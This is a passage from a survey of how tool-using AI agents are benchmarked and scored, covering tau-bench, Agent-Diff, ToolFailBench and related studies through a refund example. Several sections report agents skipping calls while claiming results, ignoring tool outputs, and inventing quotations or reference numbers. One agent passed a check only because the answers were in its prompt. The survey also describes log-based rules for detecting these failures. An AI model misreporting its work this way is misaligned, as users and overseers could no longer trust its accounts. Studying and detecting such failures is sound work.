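| Call | Compared with the reference | Compared with the current state |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order("A1074")` | wrong | wrong |
| `list_payments("A1074")` | wrong | correct |
| `issue_refund("P907", 40)` | wrong | correct |

The right-hand column separates the original mistake from its consequences, which helps a developer fix it. But under this scoring, a run that sent €40 to a stranger still gets two marks out of three. Whether the second call was correct is also debatable, since the agent had an order with someone else's name on it and should have stopped. Whoever writes the scorer has to define a correct continuation from every state the agent might reach, which is more work than writing one reference. Noorain and colleagues accept that the resulting scores are harder to compare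 across systems and that a high score no longer implies a successful task. They report both kinds of score and keep the comparison with the reference as their headline figure.

Applying the new rule to saved outputs did not require running the models again. Under this rule, an earlier error reduced accuracy by 14.9% for llama-3.1-8b and 31.6% for allam-2-7b, compared with 100% for both under the old rule. The intervals are wide (2% to 27%, and 7% to 50%). The arguments only required copying a number from the previous turn, so an earlier error might reduce accuracy more on harder calls.

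The paper extends its finding to benchmarks in general that match calls against a fixed reference, but it leaves open whether the result depends on the hidden constants. It probably does, at least in part. The customer's message still contains A1047, so the shop's agent can reread it and make calls that match the reference again.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) provide evidence of this kind of recovery in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*. They tested eight models on office workflows, such as finding an account, adding a note to it and changing its renewal date. Before the first step, they planted the wrong record in the agent's history. In 29.2% of runs, the agent still used the right record throughout. A fixed answer key could detect this because the original instruction identified the record. A strict comparison of call sequences might still have failed such a run for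 an extra lookup.

Their results also show why a test should distinguish between an agent that starts with the wrong record and one that switches to it later. Locking the agent to the first record it chose stopped the switching, but when that record was wrong, the lock tripled the number of wrong actions, from 907 to 2,746. Having a second, inexpensive model reread the original instruction before each action cut the number to 189, but led to many more needless questions to the user, 2,056 compared with 743.

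A test can also measure recovery directly by giving the agent a history that already contains errors. *ParaRecover* (2026) does this with 14 error types, and separates cases where the mistake is in the previous round from cases where it has spread over several rounds.

### FuncBenchGen: chains generated at test time

Another weakness of published benchmarks is that a model may have seen the answers during training. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with FuncBenchGen, a program that generates new tools and tasks each time it runs.

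The program generates a dependency graph in which each node is a function and each arrow shows that one function can use another's output. The model gets a list of functions with meaningless names such as `func_yep`, some starting values and a target value to find. Without seeing the graph, it must work out the order of calls by matching output types to input types. The tester sets the number of functions the solution needs, the length of the longest dependency chain, and the number of irrelevant functions in the list. A function that receives a wrong input returns a random wrong number with no error message, much as `list_payments` would return a normal-looking list for someone else's order.

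A run succeeds if the model finds the target value. The researchers tested seven models, including these:

| Model | 5 functions needed | 10 needed | 20 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

These models date from 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, so the way scores fall as more functions are needed is more informative than the scores themselves. If errors simply compounded, GPT-5's score with five functions would predict about 53% with ten and 28% with twenty, but it did considerably worse. Success also depended on the length of the longest dependency. With ten functions needed, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time when that length was a single link, but less than 30% of the time when it was four to eight links. Irrelevant functions lowered scores most when they could accept the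 output of a function the model needed, because they then looked like possible next steps.

FuncBenchGen records every call, so the researchers could classify the errors automatically. Hardly any calls named a function that didn't exist or had the wrong number of arguments. Between 67% and 81% of each model's errors came from using a value the model had not yet obtained, like a shop agent that issues a refund before looking up the payment number. In nearly all the rest, the model passed the wrong value for something it had already looked up. In one run, GPT-5 had obtained the correct number four calls earlier but passed the output of an irrelevant function instead.

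This suggested an easy fix, in which the harness repeated all the values the model had found so far, including any wrong ones, after each call. The list added no new information, but it raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3% on tasks that needed five functions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or got slightly worse. A developer could add the same reminder to a real harness but would then need to retest the agent.

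FuncBenchGen is better at exposing weaknesses than at predicting how an agent will do in a shop, because names like `get_order` and `list_payments` give a model clues that `func_yep` does not. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on chains of tools modelled on common services, with three worked examples in the prompt. GPT-5 solved 95% of tasks with five calls but only 60% of those with six. The six-call tasks also had more complicated structures.

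### TRAJECT-Bench: tools, arguments and order

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,228 real tools from ten fields, including travel, finance and email. The benchmark has 2,000 sets of independent calls, which a model can make in any order, and 1,870 chains in which each call needs something from an earlier one. Each independent set has two requests, one that spells out what the user wants and one that only hints at it. The first might ask for hotels sorted by review score, and the second for hotels "with good record".

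The benchmark's *exact match* score is the share of runs in which the model called exactly the reference tools, in the right order for chains, regardless of the arguments. For each run, *inclusion* is the proportion of the reference tools that the model called, and *usage* measures whether the arguments match. An LLM judge also compares the final answer with the expected one.

| Measure | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini |
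|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, independent calls, plain request | 84.6% | 85.1% | 81.7% |
| Exact match, independent calls, indirect request | 44.5% | 44.2% | 15.5% |
| Exact match, chains | 81.9% | 80.7% | 69.3% |
| Usage (arguments), chains | 77.5% | 80.9% | 69.2% |
| Correct final answer, chains | 81.3% | 84.8% | 67.7% |

For the two stronger models, making the calls depend on each other lowered scores by only three to four percentage points, while hinting at the request instead of stating it lowered them by about 40. A shop's customers rarely spell out which records to look up, so a test made up of plain requests would overstate how well the shop's agent handles real ones. Scores also fell as the number of tools grew, most steeply between three and five. The refund task needs three calls, so success on it is weak evidence that a model can handle a task that needs five.

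He and colleagues also looked at why runs failed. Some models confused similar tools, such as two music services' search functions. Others chose a tool from its description without checking whether they could supply its arguments, or made unnecessary calls. One model, asked about Zurich's airport, also fetched a list of every airport code in the world. Exact-match scoring counts the extra call as a failure, although an unnecessary read action only causes some delay and expense.

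Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right final answer on 84.8% of chains but matched the reference tools on only 80.7%. If the judge was accurate, the model reached the right answer without matching the reference tools on at least 4% of chains. Some of its tool choices on those chains may have been poor and others good, but we can't distinguish them by comparing with only one reference.

Kulkarni and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with two different rewards. One compared the model's calls with a reference trajectory. The other checked that the calls fitted the schemas and ran without errors, and that the final answer was right, regardless of the sequence of calls. With the first reward, the model solved none of the tasks that needed five or six calls; with the second, it solved 90%. They attribute the difference to the first reward penalizing valid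 alternative sequences, which become more common as chains grow.

Scoring without a reference would pass an agent that skips `get_order` but happens to refund the right payment. A shop can require that call before any refund and let the agent choose the other calls.

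## Scoring by what the calls changed

A test can also score what the calls did to the shop's records instead of the calls themselves. This method, called a state check, starts the agent with a known database, lets it work, and then compares the resulting database with the expected one. The test's writer has to specify the correct final database, but not the calls that should produce it.

*MCPMark* (2025), a benchmark that scores agents this way, runs each task in four steps. The harness sets up the starting state, the agent works until it replies without making another call, a script checks the final state, and the harness restores the starting state. Without the last step, a refund left over from one run could make the next run look like a double refund.

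For the customer who paid twice, the database starts with two €40 payments on order A1047, P881 and P882, and an empty list of refunds. The target is the same database with one refund of €40 on P882. Seven possible runs would score as follows:

| What the agent did | Refunds afterwards | State check |
|---|---|---|
| Called `get_order` and `list_payments`, then refunded P882 | P882, €40 | accepts |
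| Called `list_payments`, then `get_order` twice, then refunded P882 | P882, €40 | accepts |
| Refunded P907, another customer's payment | P907, €40 | rejects |
| Refunded both P881 and P882 | two refunds of €40 | rejects |
| Told the customer the money was on its way, but refunded nothing | none | rejects |
| Opened a stranger's order, then refunded P882 | P882, €40 | accepts |
| Refunded P882 without the confirmation that the shop's rules require | P882, €40 | accepts |

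The second run would fail a strict comparison with the reference trajectory, although its only fault is an unnecessary lookup. Schema validation would pass the three runs that the state check rejects. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes the same failures in business software: a correct call on the wrong record, an extra change that breaks the rules, or a good message to the customer when no record has changed. The paper introduces Thinkingbox, a Microsoft test environment. Kundu (2026) writes in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* that it grades agents on "the records they leave behind, not the sentences they generate".

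The last two runs pass but should fail. `get_order` changes nothing, so the final database is the same whether the agent opened one order or fifty. It is also the same whether the agent issued a refund before or after the customer confirmed it. An agent could make a wrong change, undo it before the end, and still pass. An email to the wrong person goes unnoticed unless the test stores sent emails as records. A developer can catch some of these errors by logging every lookup and checking the log, but then has to decide again which lookups are acceptable.

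### τ-bench

The best-known benchmark built on state checks comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, simulated the support desks of an online shop and an airline. Each task runs as a conversation:

1. The agent receives a set of tools and a policy document. The retail version has 15 tools, seven of which write, and a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The policy contains rules such as that customers can exchange an order only after delivery.
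2. A second language model plays the customer. It follows a private instruction that sets out who the customer is and what they want, and it can't see the agent's tool calls.
3. The two exchange messages, and the agent makes calls whenever it chooses, until the simulated user ends the conversation.
4. The scorer compares the final database with the one that the correct write actions would produce. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed.

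The run earns a reward of 1 only if both checks succeed, and otherwise 0:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

In one task, the simulated user is Mei Davis, who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the bottle's return, with the refund going to her credit card, and if the agent's messages contain the numbers 54.04 and 41.64.

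The instruction is this specific because only one final database can count as correct. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely completed for ambiguous wording. The double-charge task would need a similar detail, such as a rule that the shop always refunds the later of two duplicate payments.

A state check can also catch some policy violations. The tools enforce certain rules, for example by returning an error if a call names a payment method the customer doesn't have. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as how many bags an airline passenger may check for free. If it gets that number wrong, the booking in the final database shows the wrong number of paid bags.

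However, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can earn the full reward and still break the policy, as when the agent issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The search for facts is also crude, since any message containing "54.04" passes, whatever the number refers to. And where the right response is to refuse, the target database matches the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check.

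### A customer who also has tools

In technical support, the customer often has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a telecom domain in which the simulated user has a simulated phone, with 15 tools that read its status and 15 that change it. For example, the agent can enable roaming in the company's records, but only the user can turn off airplane mode. The agent has to work out what is wrong, tell the user what to do, and interpret what the user reports.

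A program builds the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with code that causes it (for example, by switching airplane mode on), one or more calls that fix it, and an assertion. An assertion is a condition that must hold at the end, such as the phone being connected. Combining the faults gives 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The program also confirms that each task's assertions hold only once all the fixes have been made.

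Assertions test less than a comparison of whole databases. An assertion that the phone is connected still passes if the agent also enabled roaming on a line that didn't need it. In a shop, an assertion that P882 has been refunded would still pass if the agent had also refunded P881.

When Barres and colleagues gave the agent all the tools, including the phone's, GPT-4.1 succeeded 18 percentage points more often than when it had to guide the user, and o4-mini 25 points more often. A test in which the agent controls everything would therefore overstate how well it performs when it has to guide a customer. Giving the user tools also made the simulation more reliable. Human reviewers found mistakes by the simulated user in 16% of the telecom conversations they read, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in the airline domain, though most of these mistakes didn't stop the agent from completing the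 task.

### Banking, and the latest scores

Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, adds a banking domain in which the agent has to find the rules it must follow. They are spread over 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The agent starts with a list of tools, but some others appear only in those documents. To handle a disputed transaction, the agent might have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The scorer checks whether the right updates reached the bank's database.

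The best model at the release, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. When Sierra gave the models the exact documents they needed, the best result was only 40%, so poor searching explains only part of the difficulty.

Scores have risen since. *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked Qwen3.8 Max first at the start of December 2026 with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These scores are too close for the order to mean much. For the airline tasks, *τ²-Bench Airline* (2026), from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many model providers, ranked Claude Fable 5 first in October with 80.2%.

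| Domain | Model | Success rate | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-4o | 61% | Yao and colleagues, 2024 |
| Retail | GPT-4.1 | 74% | Barres and colleagues, 2025 |
| Airline | GPT-4o | 35% | Yao and colleagues, 2024 |
| Airline | GPT-4.1 | 56% | Barres and colleagues, 2025 |
| Airline | Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | OpenRouter, October 2026 |
| Telecom | GPT-4.1 | 34% | Barres and colleagues, 2025 |
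| Telecom | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | Barres and colleagues, 2025 |
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 25% | Sierra, March 2026 |
| Banking | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Artificial Analysis, December 2026 |

The 2024 and 2025 rows are out of date, and better models explain only part of the rise between rows. The model playing the customer changed between the first two versions, and Sierra corrected faulty tasks in the older domains when it released the third. The differences between domains are still useful, because an agent that handles airline bookings well may fail half the time when it has to find the rules among a few hundred documents. The retail tasks are closer to the work of a shop with a two-page refund policy, and the banking tasks are closer to that of a shop with years of internal manuals.

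### Listing the changes that are allowed

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, score the difference between two snapshots of the database, one from before the run and one from after. The author of a task lists the changes that should appear in that difference. If it contains any other change, the task scores zero. For the double charge, the specification might look like this:

```json
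{
  "assertions": [
    {"diff_type": "added", "entity": "refunds",
     "where": {"order_id": "A1047", "amount_eur": 40},
     "expected_count": 1}
  ],
  "ignore_fields": ["updated_at"]
}
```

A run that issues a second refund or changes the delivery address fails, because the list doesn't include those changes. The specification identifies the order instead of the payment, so a refund of either P881 or P882 passes. Comparison with a single target database couldn't allow both. The last line excludes a timestamp that changes on every run. The disadvantage is that whoever writes the list has to foresee every legitimate change. If `issue_refund` also marks the payment as refunded and the list omits that, every correct run fails.

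τ-bench requires the final database to be identical to the target, which conflicts with Pysklo and colleagues' claim that it doesn't check whether an agent changed anything unrelated. Their claim is a fair description of the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, where only the task's assertions are checked.

Agent-Diff has 224 tasks on copies of four services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. The model writes short programs that call the services instead of filling in a schema. The shortest solutions average 5.3 calls. In one task, the model must find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and tag the other.

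Pysklo and colleagues report both a pass rate and a score that gives partial credit for each change the agent got right, although any unexpected change reduces the task's score to zero. DeepSeek V3.2 did best of the nine models tested, passing 76% of tasks, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, passing 29%. None of the nine is among the strongest current models. In the middle, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash had similar partial-credit scores, 74.9 and 73.8, but Grok passed 52% of tasks and Gemini 67%. A shop that wants whole refunds done correctly would choose Gemini if it compared pass rates, but Grok if it compared partial-credit scores.

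These results come from runs in which the models received no documentation for the services. Adding the relevant documentation raised the average pass rate by seven points. On Box, it helped most with a group of functions introduced in July 2025, after the training cutoff of most of the models. Partial-credit scores on tasks with those functions rose by 19 points, compared with about 3 on the other Box tasks. A shop's own `issue_refund` won't be in any model's training data either, so a good score on well-known services is weak evidence of how the agent will do with private ones.

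### Many tool servers at once

MCP servers are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, and one agent can connect to many of them. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) connects models to 28 live servers with 250 tools in total, for uses such as searching scientific papers, finance and weather. Each of the 104 tasks needs one to three servers, but the agent also sees ten irrelevant servers, which add more than 100 tools. The requests don't name any tools. For example, someone researching a mutation in melanoma asks for influential recent papers, trials still recruiting, and reports of side effects, with a source for everything.

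A task like this changes no records, so Wang and colleagues score the log of calls and the answer instead. A program validates each call against its schema and checks that it ran without an error. An LLM judge then grades how well the agent completed the task, chose and used its tools, and planned its work.

The two kinds of score differed widely. GPT-4o's calls fitted the schemas 98.3% of the time and GPT-5's 99.3%, but the judge gave GPT-4o 0.394 out of 1 for fulfilling the task and GPT-5 0.677. GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the 20 models, 0.749. The number of calls was a poor guide to quality. Llama 3.1 8B, which came last, made about 156 calls per task, GPT-5 made about 79, and Qwen3-235B, which came sixth, made only 16.

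MCP-Bench's servers are live, so their answers change over time and scores from different months may not be comparable. MCPMark avoids this by running MCP servers in a closed environment and checking the final state with a script. MCPMark is the better benchmark to copy for a refund agent, while MCP-Bench is more useful for an agent that mostly looks things up, provided its judge is reliable.

### Do errors in write actions matter more?

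Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, tested this on τ-bench with three models. For each run, they counted the write actions and compared the number with that in a successful reference run, then did the same for the reads:

$$d_{\text{write}} = |M - M^{*}|, \qquad d_{\text{read}} = |N - N^{*}|$$

Here $M$ and $N$ are the numbers of writes and reads in the run, and the starred letters are the corresponding numbers in the reference. A logistic regression then estimated how each extra or missing call changes the odds of success. An odds ratio of 0.35 means the odds fall to 35% of what they were.

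| Model | Domain | Odds ratio per extra or missing write | Odds ratio per extra or missing read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of tasks, which is odds of three to one. One extra or missing write at a ratio of 0.35 would reduce that to about 51%, and at 0.04 to about 11%. One extra or missing read at 0.81, the worst ratio for reads in the table, would reduce it only to about 71%. Writes made up just 14% to 18% of the agents' steps. (The paper's abstract swaps the figures for the two domains.)

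This result follows partly from how τ-bench scores runs. A run succeeds if the final database is right, so an extra refund makes it fail almost by definition, while an extra lookup can't change the database. The method also counts calls without checking their arguments. An agent that refunds €80 instead of €40 has made the right number of writes, so its distance is zero. A skipped lookup often causes failure by affecting a later write. If the agent never calls `list_payments` and so never issues the refund, the regression can attribute much of that failure to the missing refund, so ratios near 1 don't show that read errors are harmless.

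An experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence. Cuadron and colleagues added two safeguards just before each write action, a reminder of the relevant rules and a request for confirmation from a simulated user. A third safeguard kept the conversation history short. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58.0% without safeguards to 68.0% with reminders, 68.7% with confirmations and 78.7% with both. The gains were smaller for stronger models, and in two retail comparisons the success rate fell by about a point. The researchers didn't try the same safeguards on reads, so the experiment shows that checking writes is worthwhile, but not how much better it is than checking other steps.

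### Separate scores for reads and writes

Scoring reads and writes separately is useful whatever the size of those ratios. Suppose a shop runs the three-call refund task 100 times and finds 15 wrong calls out of 300, an accuracy of 95% per call. If all 15 errors are repeated lookups of the right order, they cause no wrong refunds, but if all 15 are in `issue_refund`, 15% of the refunds are wrong. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, and it will usually look better the more reads the task contains.

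For writes, the natural measure is the share of runs in which the agent made every required change and no others, as in Agent-Diff. The scorer also needs the log to confirm that the agent first did whatever the shop requires before a refund, such as opening the order and getting the customer's agreement. Another benchmark, also named *SABER* (2026), scores coding agents on both their actions and the state of the project they leave behind.

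The scorer should score reads from the log alone, based on whether the agent looked up what it needed and whether it opened anything it had no reason to see. Cuadron and colleagues describe errors in reads as "nearly harmless", which is true of a second `get_order` call on A1047, so the scorer can report that call as an inefficiency. Opening another customer's order should fail the run, even if the agent refunds the correct €40 to the right customer.

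## Skipped calls, ignored results and invented outputs

A state check can find a missing refund but not a missing lookup. Suppose a customer says the shop charged them twice, and the agent replies, "Yes, I can see two payments of €40." The reply may be true, but the agent could have written it without calling `list_payments`, by repeating the customer's claim. It would then give the same reply to a customer who was mistaken.

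An answer that cites a tool is not reliable evidence that the model called it. Soni tested two small models that never executed a call on the tasks that needed one, yet some of their answers gave plausible figures introduced by "Per" and a tool's name.

The harness's log settles the question. The harness runs every call, so if a call isn't in the log, it didn't happen.

Scoring an agent from its log of executed calls can give a very different result from scoring the text of its answers. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) rescored 33,583 runs by 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. On one set of 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program searched its answers for words from a reference text, but 5.6% when a program checked the executed calls and whether the values in the answer came from their results. The model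 had executed no tool in 94% of those runs. Three annotators who saw only a description of each task made the same mistake as the text search, accepting eight answers from agents that had called no tools.

The harness caused much of the problem. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model executed no call, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same reply. The harness took the final answer and ended the run before executing the call, so the answer could contain only the model's prediction of what the tool would return. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. These models are old, but a new one could fail the same way if its harness handles replies like this.

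Skipping calls can even make a model look robust. Gurram put a wrong argument into the first call of some runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash made almost no calls for these errors to affect, so an earlier analysis wrongly suggested that it had rejected 95% of them.

### ToolFailBench

Soni released ToolFailBench in July 2026 to distinguish types of failure that a single success rate combines. It has 1,000 single-turn tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each field, 150 tasks need a tool and 50 are controls that ask for common knowledge, such as the meaning of a financial term.

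The simulated tools return values that contradict what the model probably remembers, such as $247.83 for a share price it would put at about $180. The instructions tell the model to trust the tool even when a value looks surprising. The harness runs any tool call in the model's first reply, returns the result and blocks further calls, so the model has to answer.

Each response gets one label. Apart from correct responses and wrong answers to control questions, there are four:

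| Label | Meaning | In the double-charge example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Skip | The task needed a tool, but no valid call ran | The agent says it has found the duplicate payment, but the log has no `list_payments` call |
| Result-Ignore | The call ran, but the answer doesn't reflect its result | `list_payments` returns one payment, and the agent agrees with the customer that there were two |
| Output-Fabrication | The answer adds details that the result doesn't contain | `issue_refund` returns only "accepted", and the agent gives the customer a reference number and an arrival date |
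| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | The model called a tool on a control question | The customer asks what "duplicate charge" means, and the agent fetches their payments |

A rule classifier and two LLM judges each label the response, and the majority decides. The classifier checks the log for skipped and unnecessary calls. It then checks whether the answer contains the value that the tool returned, and whether it adds dates, status fields or similar details that the tool did not return. Rules like these can reject a correct paraphrase, so Soni added the judges. One works through a decision tree, and the other must find evidence for its label.

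Soni measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 between the judges and about 0.65 between the judges and the rules. A similar measure of agreement among all three raters was 0.78 for skipped calls but only 0.53 for ignored results, so the figures for ignored results are less certain.

Soni reports full results for 19 models. These six show the range:

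| Model | Correct tool use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Unnecessary calls on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

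Grok 4.3 had the highest score, but its lead over the next two models was small enough to be due to chance. On tasks that needed a tool, every model except Llama-3.1-8B failed most often by skipping the call. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on nearly every control question but still skipped a fifth of the calls it needed to make, so a model that calls tools often won't necessarily call them when it should.

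Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini used tools correctly about equally often, but GPT-5.4 Mini ignored results eight times as often. That difference matters for a shop because a harness can block a refund until `list_payments` has run, which would prevent many skipped calls, but it can't make the model use what the call returns.

Models ignored results most often in finance. The median rate by the rule classifier was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, excluding the two Llama models. This may be because models have seen many share prices in training. They have never seen a shop's payment records, so a shop's agent is probably more likely to fall back on what the customer says. The shop's test should therefore include customers whose claims contradict the records.

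### Calls that never start

Small models may fail to start most of the calls a task needs. Huang, Malwe and Wang's *When Agents Fail to Act* tested this in January 2026 on 1,980 invoice tasks, half of them with images. Three agents shared the work. The first read the invoice with OCR, software that turns images into text. The second searched and updated a database, and the third coordinated the others and decided whether the invoice matched the records.

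Huang and colleagues sorted failures into twelve categories, by tool (OCR, database query or database update) and by type: the call didn't start properly, it had wrong arguments, the tool returned an error, or the result made a later step fail. Most of the errors were calls that didn't start properly. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, and its last three columns count these failures in the 990 image tasks.

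| Model size (parameters) | All tasks completed | OCR call not started | Query not started | Update not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 13.9% | 0 | 0 | 881 |
| 7 billion | 57.3% | 369 | 151 | 30 |
| 14 billion | 96.6% | 0 | 38 | 15 |
| 32 billion | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 72 billion | 95.1% | 0 | 28 | 12 |

The smallest model failed to start the database update in 89% of the image tasks and 76% of the text tasks. The 32-billion-parameter model and GPT-4.1 made no errors of any kind. Larger models didn't always do better, since the largest Qwen2.5 model did slightly worse than the next largest.

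The table can't show that the 7-billion-parameter model is much better at updates than the smallest one, although it seems to be. The error counts add up to the number of failed tasks, so each failed task has only one error. A model that fails to read the invoice never reaches the update, so the test doesn't show how it would have handled it.

The category "not started" also includes calls that the model attempted but got wrong. Huang and colleagues read 200 "not started" failures from three small models. About 68% were omissions, in which the model wrote an ordinary answer instead of a call, and the other 32% were malformed calls, with invented tool names or broken JSON. A strict mode should prevent most malformed calls but not omissions.

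### Finding skipped calls in the log

A capable model can also skip every call because of a setting in the harness. Ye and Lin were choosing a model at the chipmaker Infineon to extract figures from electronic component datasheets. They report in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (August 2026) that Qwen3.5-27B passed the accuracy check on every figure without opening a datasheet.

Ye and Lin had used a setting that forces the model's output into a fixed JSON format. On the server that ran Qwen, the setting applied from the start of each reply and blocked the marker that begins a tool call. The model filled in the JSON anyway and invented quotations from the datasheet. Ye and Lin fixed the problem by having the model submit its answer through a tool call.

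A later code review found that the prompt contained the expected answers, which is probably how the model got the figures right. Memory can also help a model pass. After removing the answers from the prompt, the researchers gave three models the same 25 questions with no access to the documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 17 and got seven right, each time with an invented quotation. Qwen3.6-27B answered five and got none right.

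Ye and Lin wrote two rules to find such runs. Both apply only to runs that passed the accuracy check, and neither looks at the extracted figure:

1. *Tool-bypass* flags a run that made no call to open or search the datasheet.
2. *Verification-skipped* flags a run that opened the datasheet but never used full-text search or table extraction, the tools suited to a second look.

The rules flagged none of 207 ordinary runs by three models. But those runs covered only 25 different figures, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 11% per figure. The researchers also created 50 faulty runs by withholding one group of tools or the other and supplying a correct figure. The rules caught all 50, and the accuracy check caught none. This result was guaranteed, because the faults removed exactly the calls that the rules check for.

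Neither rule can detect whether the agent read the right document. In another 100 runs, the tools worked normally but returned either nothing or pages from a different component's datasheet. The models usually declined to answer. They gave eight answers, all wrong, six of which accurately reported the contents of the wrong datasheet. Ye and Lin recommend sending flagged runs to a person instead of blocking them automatically.

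A shop could write similar rules for refunds:

```text
Flag the run if:
- issue_refund ran before list_payments had run for that order
- the payment_id in issue_refund appears in no earlier result
- the agent announced a refund, but no issue_refund call succeeded
```

The first rule catches agents that act too early, a frequent cause of failure in the ten model-harness combinations tested in *From Evidence to Action* (2026). The second catches the correct guess of P882 that all three single-call scoring rules miss. The third also requires checking the agent's message, but a keyword search may be enough for that.

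Basu (2026) automates this kind of comparison in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. For each executed call, the software that runs the tools signs a receipt the model can't forge, then checks the model's statements against the receipts. The system detected 94.2% of invented references to tools and 87.6% of misstated counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

### Results that the model never reads

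An executed call doesn't prove that the model received the result. Many harnesses save long results to a file and give the model only an index or a short preview. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this with a chemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions. The simulator writes its results to a report. The model can also have the simulator write chosen values to a second file, with more digits.

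When the models received only an index of the report, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT models usually read the second file instead, which led to mistakes. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated the longer number to 2.750 and chose the wrong option.

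To isolate the cause, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after a successful simulation and continued the same run with either the report in the conversation or only the index. The model answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report and 61.8% with only the index. Telling the models to round properly didn't help, but when told to answer from the report, they gave the right answer about 99% of the time if they had seen the right value.

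The researchers located each failure by checking whether any call had produced the right value, whether that value had reached the model, and whether the model had used it. A shop can check a refund the same way. If a long payment list went to a file that the agent never opened, the agent probably got the payment ID P882 from somewhere else.

A tool call may also return nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* reports an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Flash received results without the value it had asked for. When the result had an error status, the model always reported the failure honestly. When the status was "ok" but the value had been blacked out, 45.3% of its responses gave an unsupported value or a false reason for refusing.

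Comparing the answer with the log catches many invented values, but *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that this check misses most answers based on truncated data. If `list_payments` returns only the first of two payments, an agent's report of a single charge matches the log. To catch the error, the scorer would have to know that the list was incomplete.

### Deciding when a call is needed

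ToolFailBench's controls test whether a model leaves tools alone when a question is plainly general. Harder cases depend on what the model can do by itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built the When2Tool benchmark to study them. Unlike BFCL's irrelevance tests, it always offers a suitable tool, but it varies how much the model needs one. Its 2,700 test tasks cover three kinds of need, each at three levels of difficulty:

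| Reason for needing a tool | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation is too large | 20 + 20 | Arithmetic with numbers in the trillions |
| The model doesn't know the fact | The capital of France | A fact about an invented entity |
| The procedure has too many steps | The output of `print(2+3)` | The output of a program with 20 rounds of calculation |

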